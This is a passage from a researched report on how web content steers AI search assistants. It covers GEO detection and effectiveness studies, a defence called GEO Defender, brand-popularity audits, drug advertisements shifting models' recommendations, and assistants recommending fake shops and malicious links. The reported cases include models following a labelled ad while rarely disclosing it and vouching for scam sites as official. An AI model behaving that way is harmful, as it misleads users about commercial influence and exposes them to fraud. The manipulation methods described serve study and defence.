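| All different pages | 10,095 | 898 | 8.90% |

When the researchers gave every query equal weight, the gap between Gemini and Google grew to 1.43 points (95% interval 0.46 to 2.41). The difference is therefore probably real, but it doesn't show that Gemini favors pages because they are optimized. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results were more likely to include popular, government and university websites, which have less to gain from GEO.

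The detector flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages, 19 of 434 YouTube pages and 11 of 54 Amazon pages. Sellers may optimize their pages more than encyclopedists do, but the detector may also mistake ordinary product listings, full of specifications and selling points, for optimized pages. The benchmark provides little evidence of how often it wrongly flags shop pages, because the human-written pages came from 14 websites, including Wikipedia, the BBC and the World Health Organization, and none was a shop.

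Chu and colleagues also checked the references on the flagged pages. About 69% of the 6,663 references were rated low in verifiability, nearly always because the source had little editorial accountability, such as a promotional or user-written website. The share was 74% for flagged pages from Gemini and 46% for those from Google. The researchers did not check references on unflagged pages, so ordinary pages on the same subjects might do no better.

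### Correcting for false alarms

Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of unoptimized pages that the detector correctly leaves alone, so the false-positive rate is 1 − specificity. The flagged pages are a mixture of optimized pages that the detector caught and ordinary pages that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

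Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The benchmark's overall error rates give a sensitivity of 552/602 = 0.917 and a specificity of 344/360 = 0.956. The estimate is then (0.089 + 0.956 − 1) / (0.917 + 0.956 − 1), or about 5.1%.

Chu and colleagues ran a second test, on 281 optimized texts and 281 ordinary web pages. The detector caught 89% of the optimized texts and wrongly flagged three of the ordinary pages. Correcting for those rates leaves the estimate at 8.9%. But all the ordinary pages dated from before October 2022, so the test didn't measure how often the detector wrongly flags AI-written pages.

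The dates of the search results allow another check on the detector. Of the 1,976 pages with a usable modification date, 1,684 were dated between 2023 and 2026. The other 292 were presumably older, and subtracting the published counts shows that the detector flagged 12 of them (4.1%). These are probably false alarms, since hardly anyone could have been optimizing for AI search before 2023. Some owners, however, may have edited their pages later without updating the date.

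| Basis for the false-positive rate | False-positive rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second test, older web pages | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Search results apparently dated before 2023 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Benchmark, all unoptimized texts | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Benchmark, AI-written texts only | 11.7% | Below zero |

(The second row borrows its sensitivity from the benchmark.)

If the false-positive rate on real pages were 8.9%, the numerator of the fraction would be zero, and false alarms could account for every flagged page. The detector had a higher false-positive rate than that on AI-written texts, but at the benchmark's error rates, about three-quarters of ordinary pages would have to be AI-written for the overall rate to reach 8.9%.

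The real share seems to be much lower. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in the public archive Common Crawl. They combined two AI-text detectors and corrected for both detectors' errors. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, as did 32.8% of pages entirely in English. If 32.8% of ordinary search results were AI-written, the GEO detector's false-positive rate would be about 4.4%, and the corrected estimate would be about 5.2%.

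An estimate of 5% to 9% is therefore reasonable if the detector performs about as well on real pages as it did in the tests. That is a big assumption, because the tests seem to have included few commercial pages. The estimate could also be too low if real companies mostly make small edits, because the detector may be missing many of their pages. Before paired training, the same model caught only about a third of the texts that one method had optimized very lightly.

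### More optimization or more AI writing?

Among pages that gave a modification date, the flagged share rose every year.

| Year last modified | Pages | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 165 | 4 | 2.42% |
| 2024 | 299 | 21 | 7.02% |
| 2025 | 578 | 74 | 12.80% |
| 2026 | 642 | 105 | 16.36% |

AI-written text also became much more common over these years, and the detector is more likely to flag it by mistake, which explains some of the rise. In the benchmark, the false-positive rate was 10.8 percentage points higher for AI-written texts than for others, so if another 10% of ordinary pages became AI-written, the flagged share would rise by about 1.1 points.

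Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of English-only pages with AI text grew by 10.8 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, or about 17 points in total. That growth would add roughly 1.8 points of false alarms, which would explain about a fifth of the 9.3-point rise in the flagged share between the 2024 and 2026 groups.

It probably explains more than that, because recently modified pages are likely to contain more AI text than the average page. But even if every unoptimized page modified in 2026 were AI-written, the false-positive rate would be 11.7%, and the corrected estimate would still be that about 6% of pages are optimized.

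The 11.7% is the weak point in this argument because it comes from only 120 texts and has a 95% interval of about 7% to 19%. If the true rate is near 19%, false alarms on AI-written pages could account for the whole 2026 figure. The benchmark's AI-written articles were also fairly neutral, since models wrote them from summaries of pages by established publishers. A plumbing firm's AI-generated blog post may sound much more like an optimized page.

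Only about 20% of the pages had a usable date, and that date shows when the owner last changed the page, not when anyone optimized it. Chu and colleagues call the rise a descriptive trend and don't treat it as proof that GEO is spreading. Running the detector on archived copies of the same pages from different years would be a better test, particularly if the researchers also knew which copies contained AI text.

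### AI-written pages among the sources

A separate audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, May 2026), directly tested the pages that AI assistants cite for AI writing. The researchers put 712 questions from real users about politics, health and the environment to the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified 3,056 of those (16%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

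Copilot had the highest rate, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low compared with the others, because it is 765 out of all 10,453 pages that ChatGPT cited, including those whose text the researchers couldn't read. If they could read about 73% of its pages, as they could overall, the rate would be closer to 10%.

Allaham and Diakopoulos checked Pangram on 200 human-written and 200 AI-written texts, and it made no mistakes. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. If all those articles were AI-written, which the researchers couldn't confirm, the same correction as before would raise the overall figure from 16% to about 23%. This is close to the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web as a whole and below their figure for English-only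 pages. The comparison shows no sign that assistants prefer AI-written sources, although the two studies used different detectors and different kinds of pages.

The 16% can't serve as a measure of optimization, because an honest charity may use AI to write a leaflet and a marketer can optimize a page without AI.

### Whether optimization works

Companies that sell GEO have a reason to say that it works, and careless comparisons will often support them. When Chen and Koudas compared pages across websites, pages with question-and-answer blocks had 18% more citations, but within a website the blocks made no significant difference. The blocks were more common on websites that did well for other reasons. The most-cited quarter of websites had them on 43% of their pages, and the least-cited quarter on 23%.

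All the page features that Chen and Koudas measured, including how well the text matched the questions, together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages of the same website. How often and how prominently ChatGPT's own search retrieved the page explained 32%, and the page's owner can influence retrieval only indirectly.

Their findings agree with an earlier benchmark, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which they summarize as showing that most GEO methods are ineffective or harmful. *C-SEO Bench* tested methods for rewriting pages on two tasks and in six subject areas. Rewriting did little to move a page up the order of citations, while traditional search optimization, which aims to move a page up the list of retrieved results, had a much larger effect. The paper also describes GEO as zero-sum, because one page can move up only if another moves down.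 Any advantage should therefore shrink as more page owners adopt the same methods. The benchmark covered only legitimate methods, so its results don't apply to hidden instructions or other manipulation.

Optimization did better in a newer experiment. For *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) published product pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had an original page and five rewritten ones, with the same specifications and nearly the same price. In November they reported how ChatGPT (with GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok in Expert mode had ranked each brand's six pages.

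CORE, the most effective method by far, repeatedly adjusts a text in response to its rankings. Its version came first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with 17% expected by chance. The original page had the worst average position on all three, so even the weaker rewrites usually helped.

The pages in this test didn't have to compete for retrieval, which is the hardest part of the problem. The researchers gave the assistants the pages' addresses and told them to read every one. CORE had also received feedback from ChatGPT's rankings of these same products before the final test.

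The advantage also depended on link order. With equal prices, Gemini ranked CORE's version first for 83% of brands when the links were in random order, but for only 24% and 29% in two fixed orders. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening web pages, most often ranked the original first and on average ranked CORE's version last.

In another method in the experiment, a language model is told to add compelling statistics and allowed to make them up. All 80 product descriptions written this way contained numbers that the specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". These versions came first for only 5% to 11% of brands, so inventing figures wasn't particularly effective.

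The studies are easier to reconcile if we separate retrieval from selection. Rewriting a page can help a lot once a model has retrieved it and is choosing between a few similar products. But most pages are never retrieved, and the usual GEO advice doesn't seem to help with retrieval.

### Filtering out optimized pages

AI companies could try to ignore optimized pages. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, September 2026) presents a two-stage defense called GEO Defender. First, a small model ranks the retrieved pages. It was trained to put an original page above its optimized version, so that fewer optimized pages reach the assistant. Second, the assistant receives written guidelines on which sources to trust. Another model drafted these guidelines by comparing successful and failed answers.

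In each test, the researchers took ten pages for a question and replaced one with an optimized version. They tried seven optimization methods, four of which had not been used to build the defense. The assistants were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM-5.2.

Without a defense, 50.3% of answers used the optimized page as a source, compared with 6.2% with GEO Defender. The first figure overstates the gain from optimization, because some answers would have used the original page anyway.

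Simpler defenses did much worse. Removing pages with statistically unusual text left the rate at 50.0%, and a general warning about manipulated sources reduced it only to 47.0%. The warning also made GPT-5.5 noticeably less likely to use ordinary pages.

GEO Defender seemed to do little harm by the researchers' measures. Without a defense, answers used ordinary pages 87.8% as much, on average, as they did when no page was optimized. With GEO Defender, this rose to 94.1%, and answer quality, as judged by GPT-5.5, fell by only 0.01.

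The average does not show a trade-off on GPT-5.5, where the use of ordinary pages fell from 89.7% to 86.7%. With the ranking stage alone, the use of ordinary pages was 98.8%, and 10.1% of answers used the optimized page. Adding the guidelines cut use of the optimized page to 5.0%, but the answers then used considerably less from ordinary pages.

The defense has a larger drawback that these numbers don't measure. The optimized pages in the tests were meant to keep the originals' facts, so the defense was pushing down accurate pages because of how they were written. If a small clinic hires a consultant to make its accurate website clearer to AI assistants, a filter like this might hide it, and the tests would count that as a success. A false claim on a plainly written page could still pass, because the ranking stage was trained to recognize optimization, not falsehood.

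Chu and colleagues advise against using their detector to block or remove pages automatically, for much the same reason. Filters that look only at text also have trouble with coordinated accounts like those Tang and colleagues traced.

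## Which brands assistants recommend when nobody is known to be interfering

AI assistants often name brands even when nobody has paid for articles or hidden instructions. To judge whether a suspected campaign worked, we need to know how often the assistants would have named the brand anyway. Several audits from 2026 provide a rough baseline, because the researchers didn't choose their questions to test any particular campaign. The audits can't rule out planted content, though, since the assistants read some pages that companies had probably written with AI in mind.

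### Well-known brands start ahead

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, measured how a brand's popularity in Italy affects its chance of appearing in AI answers. For this audit, published in November, they collected phrases that people search for when shopping for insurance, travel, sports goods, and fashion or beauty products. They left out any phrase that named a brand, and a language model turned 80 of the rest into questions, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. The researchers put these to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar through developer interfaces. They asked each question alone and with three different descriptions of the buyer, with web search on and off, ten times each:

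80 questions × 4 versions × 2 search settings × 10 repeats × 3 assistants = 19,200 answers.

The researchers measured a brand's popularity by the number of Google searches for its name in Italy each month. More popular brands came up significantly more often in 23 of the 24 combinations of assistant, sector and search setting. On average, a brand with ten times as many searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100.

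That is more than it sounds, because most brands rarely appear at all. Assistants named brands from the least popular fifth in less than 1% of answers, and those from the most popular fifth in 1.2% to 5.3%, depending on the assistant. These rates are far below those Tang and colleagues found, which were 52% for Chinese clients and 68% for category leaders, mainly because Tang's team asked about each client's own type of product. The questions behind the lower rates also covered products that some brands don't sell. An Italian motor insurer, for example, has no reason to appear in an answer about travel insurance.

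The audit probably understates the disadvantage of obscure brands. It covers 1,176 brands, each named at least five times by at least one assistant, so it omits brands that the assistants never named.

It is also debatable whether this preference is a bias. A brand that many people search for may be good, cheap or widely available, and Monaco and colleagues acknowledge that recommending it may be what users want. The reason doesn't matter much for a baseline, because a famous brand will appear more often than an obscure one even if neither has done anything improper.

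### What web search changes

Turning on web search barely changed the advantage of popular brands. On average, a brand ten times as popular as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per 100 with search off and 0.89 more with search on, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.03 to 0.07. Monaco and colleagues conclude that the models' memory already favors popular brands and that search doesn't correct this.

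The assistants may still have drawn on the web. When GPT-5.5 could search, 95.5% of the brands it named appeared in at least one page the search returned. Answers based on similar searches also tended to name similar brands. Web pages may favor the same companies as the models do. If so, search would change where a name comes from but not how often popular names appear.

The model's memory can also affect what it searches for. In travel, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 named were already in its first search, before it had read any pages, compared with 7% of the least popular. The gap was much smaller in insurance, where the figures were 8% and 1%.

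Gemini searched in only 44% of the cases where it could, so more than half of its "search on" answers came from memory. This weakens the comparison because it would make the two settings look alike. The other two assistants searched at least 98% of the time, so their results are more informative.

A few details about the buyer reduced the advantage of popular brands. The advantage was 0.98 answers per 100 when the researchers asked a question alone, and 0.80 when they described a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible. Audits that leave out such details may therefore overstate how often popular brands appear for people who explain what they need.

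Monaco and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to separate the effect of a brand's name from the quality of its products. They gave four models (the original three plus DeepSeek V3.2) a question and five product pages to rank, with search off. On one page, they changed the brand and product names but kept every other word. With its real names, the page's average rank was 3.21, compared with 3.65 under an invented brand. But it ranked about equally well under a famous brand and a less famous one.

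Once a model has the product details, whether it recognizes the brand matters, but extra fame adds little. Fame probably matters more earlier, when the model selects brands to consider or search for. Some caution about unknown names may be useful, since fraudulent sellers also have unfamiliar names. Rewriting the page in a more fluent or authoritative style, without changing the facts, improved its rank by only 0.02 places.

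### The same question, different products

A second audit tested whether people who ask the same question get the same recommendations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) took 117 questions about physical products from public collections of real chatbot conversations. In September 2026, the researchers asked each question three times on the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini and in Google Search, using internet connections in the Netherlands. The Gemini website used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The ChatGPT website did not display its model, but the chatbot identified itself as GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers could recover an AI Overview for 134 of the 351 Google searches.

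The similarity score for two answers is the number of products that appear in both, divided by the number of distinct products in the two answers combined. The score is 1 for identical recommendations and 0 for answers with no products in common. The second row of the table shows how many products two lists of five would share at each score.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
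| Overlap between repeated answers | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| Products shared by two lists of five | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Answers with a first-person preference | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Answers that called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

(The last two rows cover only answers that recommended a product or brand.)

Two ChatGPT answers to the same question differed about as much as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview. The true overlap is somewhat higher than measured, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three and by far the most likely to present a recommendation as its own pick. A user who asked only once would have little indication that the next answer might be different.

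The cited sources also changed between answers. A single ChatGPT answer cited an average of 2.65 websites, while three answers to the same question cited an average of 5.56 different websites in total. An auditor who asks only once would therefore miss, on average, more than half of the websites cited across three answers.

Whether an answer will name a particular brand can be easier to predict than the whole list of brands. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, analyzed 34,960 answers that GPT and Gemini models gave between June and September 2026. The questions came from clients of Aiso, which tracks brands in AI answers and published the study, and none of the questions named the client. A new answer named the client less than 2% of the time when the previous answer to the same question had not named it and the new one did not cite the client's website. The figure was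 over 80% when the previous answer had named the client and the new one cited its website.

These results are compatible with the low overlap in the September audit. For a given question, most brands are reliably absent from the answers, a few are reliably present, and the rest appear only sometimes. This last group is the most likely to give a false impression that a campaign has worked.

### Citations of brands and sellers

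Companies have an interest in what their own websites say, but citing those sites is not a sign of manipulation. If someone asks how long a mattress warranty lasts, the manufacturer's page may be the best source.

*Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) examined 131,512 citations in a June 2026 audit of answers about 66 brands, with questions in 12 European languages. In the November revision, 17.6% of the citations led to websites associated with the brand. The share was about 21% for Perplexity, 16% for OpenAI's system and 6% for Gemini. Perplexity supplied more than two-thirds of the citations, so it strongly influences the overall figure. The data do not reliably identify the model versions. Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers.

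Software can easily mislabel links, as the Gemini figure shows. Gemini's links passed through a Google address that hid their destination, and the original labels marked only one as leading to a company website. The number rose to 1,477 after Żatuchin used the destinations recorded elsewhere in the data. No one has checked a sample of the labels by hand, and some of the "brand" sites may belong to dealers or related companies.

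The remaining 82.4% were not necessarily independent, because a paid article on a news portal would have counted as an outside source. They included Wikipedia, the most cited site in 11 of the 12 languages.

The mix was different for shopping questions. In AI Overviews, retailers and marketplaces made up 17.8% of the displayed websites and manufacturers another 16.1%, so about a third belonged to companies that make or sell products. ChatGPT and Gemini relied more on publishers and product reviewers, which made up 56.7% of ChatGPT's sources and 45.2% of Gemini's. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory because a language model sorted the websites and the researchers checked only some of its decisions.

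They also found that developer interfaces were a poor guide to what users see. When they sent the same questions to ChatGPT's website and its developer interface moments apart, the cited websites overlapped by only 12%, and the developer interface cited manufacturers more often. For Gemini the overlap was 14.8%. An audit that uses only developer interfaces could therefore be misleading about how much users depend on companies' own pages.

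A company seems to benefit when an assistant cites its website. In Tannenbaum's data, GPT named the client in 49% of answers that cited the client's website without having searched for the client by name. When neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search results or queries, GPT named the client in 2.8% of answers. Gemini's rates were 58.4% and 3.8%. The differences remained large when comparing repeated answers to the same question. But the citation may not have caused the mention, since an assistant that is already going to recommend a company may choose its website as a source.

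### An advertisement with a label

Preferences for familiar names also affect medical advice. Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*, describes a *Nature Health* study in which five AI models favored well-known drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient, even though the experiment included no advertisements. In a simulation, the models' choices substantially raised spending on medicines.

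Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested how drug advertisements affect the drugs that AI models recommend. Their paper, *Pharmaceutical advertising and drug recommendations by consumer-facing artificial intelligence*, appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. They tested 12 GPT, Gemini and Claude models, in the versions available in February 2026, on 33 cases written by physicians. In the main experiment, the models had to choose one of four drugs for a patient. The researchers sometimes placed a real drug advertisement, clearly labelled, immediately before the case. The advertisement described the product but contained no instruction to recommend it.

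*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) analyzed 258,559 responses and found that models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it. The models therefore chose the drug nearly three-quarters as often when there was no advertisement. A researcher who saw only the responses with the advertisement could easily have blamed it for the whole 47.6%.

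The average also combines models that responded very differently. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026) reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models, increases of 3 to 18 points for the OpenAI models, and no clear effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to always choosing it.

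The advertisements mostly changed which acceptable treatment the models recommended. They did not clearly lead the models to recommend unproven supplements or unsuitable drugs. This makes the influence hard to notice, because a doctor who reviewed one answer would probably find nothing wrong with it.

This differs from covert promotion in two ways. The label identified the text as paid, whereas a planted Reddit comment or review appears to come from someone who gains nothing from the sale. The researchers also put the advertisement directly into the prompt, so the assistant didn't have to find it. The 12.7-point increase is therefore closer to the success rate of a planted comment that an agent has already retrieved than to the share of everyday answers that advertising would change.

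The models were given a labeled advertisement, but someone who saw only the answer would often have known no more about the commercial influence than if the advertisement had been secret. When the models explained their choice in their own words, only 29.9% of the responses mentioned the advertisement. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the advertisement's arguments, compared with 19.4% for the other responses.

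The experiment doesn't show that advertisements sold in ChatGPT have this effect, because the company may keep them out of the text that the model reads. A chatbot could also promote a sponsor's products itself. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested this with books. The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than for others. They used nearly the same sales tactics when they disclosed the sponsorship.

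### Separating a campaign from fame

Suppose an Italian insurer has bought promotional articles, and an assistant with web search names it in 53 of 1,000 answers about insurance. The assistant names a smaller rival that bought no articles in 44. The insurer's lead would not by itself show that the articles caused it.

The rival is a control brand, a comparable brand with no known campaign that shows what to expect without one. But it differs from the insurer in popularity, which we have to allow for. If people search for the insurer ten times as often, we would expect it to lead by about 0.9 points based on the Italian audit, which matches the lead we see. The insurer's 5.3% is also ordinary for a brand in the most popular fifth, at least on the assistant that named such brands most often. These figures give us no reason to think the articles worked.

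Now suppose the insurer appears in 8.3% of answers instead. We can repeat the questions with search off so that the assistant can't retrieve the articles.

| | Search off | Search on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 5.3% | 8.3% | +3.0 points |
| Rival | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.0 points |

The difference between the two changes is

(8.3 − 5.3) − (4.4 − 4.4) = 3.0 points.

We subtract the rival's change because search can affect every brand, for instance by making answers longer. In the audit, search changed the advantage of a brand ten times as popular as another by only 0.02 points, so popularity is unlikely to explain a rise of 3.0. The cause is probably something on the web, which could be the paid articles or, for example, a good newspaper review. To find out, we would have to open the retrieved pages and check who published them.

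Even then, chance could explain much of the rise. With 1,000 independent answers for each search setting, the 3.0-point rise would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points, or more if many of the answers came from the same few questions. The 0.9-point lead in the first example would have a margin of about 1.9 points, so it could be entirely due to chance.

Repeated runs matter because a brand that an assistant names in only 5.3% of answers on average still has a 42% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent answers.

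A real test should include several control brands, because a brand's popularity is a poor predictor of how often assistants recommend it. In the Italian audit, the correlation between the two was never above 0.47. The controls should also be about as well known as the suspected brand. The category leaders in the Chinese study did not meet that condition.

The auditor also has to confirm that the assistant searched. If it searched in only 44% of answers, as Gemini did, a 3.0-point effect in those answers would average only 1.3 points across all answers. The auditor can turn search off in developer interfaces, but their sources differ so much from those on the public websites that the auditor should also check how often the assistant names the brand on the public websites. If the paid articles were already in the model's training data, they could raise the insurer's rate in both columns, and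 the comparison would miss that part of their effect.

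## Fake and risky shops in shopping answers

An AI assistant can recommend a good brand but send the buyer to a fake shop. Scammers copy a brand's logo, photos and product descriptions onto their own websites, then send customers counterfeits, junk or nothing. Assistants sometimes recommend these websites or present them as the brand's official store.

The most direct measurement comes from Podqi, which Axios (2025) describes as an AI-powered platform for protecting intellectual property. According to its press release on VCAonline, Podqi finds fake storefronts on behalf of brands and gets them taken down. A high figure helps advertise that service, though this doesn't make the figure wrong.

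### Podqi's test of 151 brands

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. The brands ranged from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes some of the questions, which asked what the top websites for buying a brand were, whether the brand shipped internationally and what regional websites it had. Both articles name the assistants but not the model versions.

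Podqi counted shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses as risky. Because it includes abandoned addresses, the overall rate does not measure only live scam shops. A scammer could later take over an abandoned address, and an assistant that had learned to suggest it would then send buyers to a fake shop.

Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%, or about 9% across all three. These percentages include every answer that contained a risky site's address, even if the assistant mentioned it only to warn the user.

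Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026), based on a CBS News report, gives a higher figure, saying that more than 18% of the answers in Podqi's study drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website. The two figures probably reflect different definitions. An "invalid" site may be just a dead link, and an answer can draw on a page without showing it to the user as a shop. Without a breakdown of the 18%, the 9% is the safer figure because its definition is clearer.

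The rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, within a month. The assistants may have improved, or someone may have shut down a few fake shops that had been appearing in many answers. Podqi also wrote its own questions, so its figures don't measure how many real shoppers saw a risky site or lost money.

Google and OpenAI responded that they were still improving the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

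### Shown, recommended or warned against

Of all answers, 9% showed a risky site. Among those, 57% recommended it as a place to shop (about 5% of all answers), 34% showed it without comment (about 3%) and 9% advised the user to avoid it (about 1%).

| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of risky answers | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it | 57% | 5.1% |
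| Showed it without comment | 34% | 3.1% |
| Warned against it | 9% | 0.8% |

So about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site.

The 57% is an average across three products that behaved differently. If Podqi collected about the same number of answers from each, Perplexity produced more than half of the risky answers (15 ÷ 27, or 56%), so the average mostly reflects Perplexity. ChatGPT warned the user in 24% of its risky answers. The overall warning rate was only 9%, so Perplexity and Gemini together must have warned users in roughly 3% of theirs.

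ChatGPT therefore recommended a risky site in at most 76% of the 8% of its answers that showed one, or about 6% of all its answers. Applying the 57% average to each product gives rough guesses of 8.6% for Perplexity, 4.6% for ChatGPT and 2.3% for Gemini.

The worst answers also vouched for the shops they recommended. When Podqi asked where to buy Stüssy clothing, Perplexity named a site whose address was the brand's name with "us-" in front. Perplexity called the site the official website and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items".

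### Why small brands and regional questions did worst

Risky sites came up about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones. A famous brand's real address probably appears thousands of times in an assistant's training data, and a search for the brand returns plenty of genuine pages. A small brand may have only one official website and a few reviews, which is close to a data void.

In 2025, the security company Netcraft found a similar pattern with banks: smaller banks and credit unions fared worse than global ones. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* attributes this to the fact that they appear less in training data, which makes a model more likely to invent a web address for them.

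Questions about international shipping and regional websites produced a risky site in 16% of answers. Many brands have no regional websites, so asking for a brand's regional websites can be a leading question. Few companies publish a page saying they have no regional sites, but a scammer who registers the brand's name with a country code has a page that matches the question almost perfectly. The assistants also sometimes made up regional shops for brands that had none.

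Taking down a fake shop helps when the model copied the shop's address, but it does nothing about an address that the model made up, which a scammer could register later.

### Cloned shops and wrong telephone numbers

Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found that ChatGPT recommended clones of well-known retailers' websites, including those of defunct shops. The clones were designed to steal shoppers' bank details. ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* lists the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley and the homeware chain Dunelm among the targets.

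A defunct shop is an attractive target because people still know its name and the model may still associate it with good products. Once the official website is gone, a clone may be the only page that looks like a working store. But closure can't fully explain this, because Dunelm is still trading and tells customers to use only its official channels.

OpenAI said it had permanently removed the sites that Ask Silver flagged. This protects users from those addresses, but scammers can now build a convincing copy of a shop in hours. Ask Silver's examples are individual cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often ChatGPT recommends such copies.

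Phone numbers carry a similar risk, because someone who calls what they believe is a company's helpline may give their card details to whoever answers. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, tested seven AI models with 178 questions about named brands for *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. It advises brands to fix their own customer service pages first.

The headline error rate of 36% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. ChatGPT was the least accurate model, with 68% of its numbers correct, and Gemini was the most accurate, with 89%. The average error rate can't be higher than ChatGPT's 32%, so the headline figure and the model figures must count different things.

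A wrong number may be out of date or belong to another department rather than to a scammer. The test suggests how a scammer's number could get into an answer, because 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites such as the directory GetHuman, where a scammer may be able to add or change a listing. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Tests of malicious links

Two research groups have looked for malicious links more generally, mostly outside shopping. The older study, *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT's search ran on GPT-4o at the time.

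The researchers started with lists of reported malicious websites from late 2024, checked them by hand and sampled 100. GPT-4o extracted five keywords from each site and turned them into a natural question, such as how to use a certain cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers then put the questions to seven AI search products and recorded whether any malicious site appeared. The sites included phishing pages and scams, but also piracy, gambling and adult content.

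The table gives the number of questions, out of 100, at each level of risk.

| Product | Cited a malicious site without a warning | Cited one but gave a warning or the official site | Listed one only among its sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 44 | 4 | 16 |
| Kimi | 40 | 6 | 14 |
| TextCortex | 29 | 2 | 13 |
| Perplexity Pro | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Doubao | 18 | 5 | 18 |
| Copilot | 11 | 6 | (no source list) |
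| ChatGPT Search | 5 | 4 | 31 |

On average, 24% of answers cited a malicious site without a warning. This is far higher than any rate in Podqi's test, but the researchers built every question from the text of a malicious site. The 24% therefore applies to questions that closely match a malicious page, which are rare in everyday use.

Luo and colleagues also entered the bare keywords. The average across the seven products was 24% for both keywords and natural questions, although the paper concludes that natural questions are safer. ChatGPT's citations without a warning did fall from 12 to 5 with natural questions, but this was offset by Doubao and Kimi, which each did worse by eight answers.

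The keyword results show that an assistant can retrieve a bad page without recommending it. ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious addresses per query, more than most of the other assistants, but cited only 13% of them. Perplexity retrieved fewer but cited 71% of them. Good filtering after retrieval can evidently make up for a poor search.

Luo and colleagues built a filtering defense that dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers, but it also labeled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious.

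In a more recent test in June 2026, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the online accounts of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 49. Each answer contained about seven links, so malicious ones made up only 0.28% of all links. Perplexity again did worst. When asked for the official website of the department store Kohl's, one assistant recommended a fake shop.

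The 1.7% doesn't contradict Podqi's 9%. Netcraft asked about large brands, which should be easier for assistants to get right, and counted only links to sites that attackers controlled. Podqi included small brands, suspected counterfeits and abandoned addresses. Netcraft also sells detection and takedown services, so its interests are similar to Podqi's.

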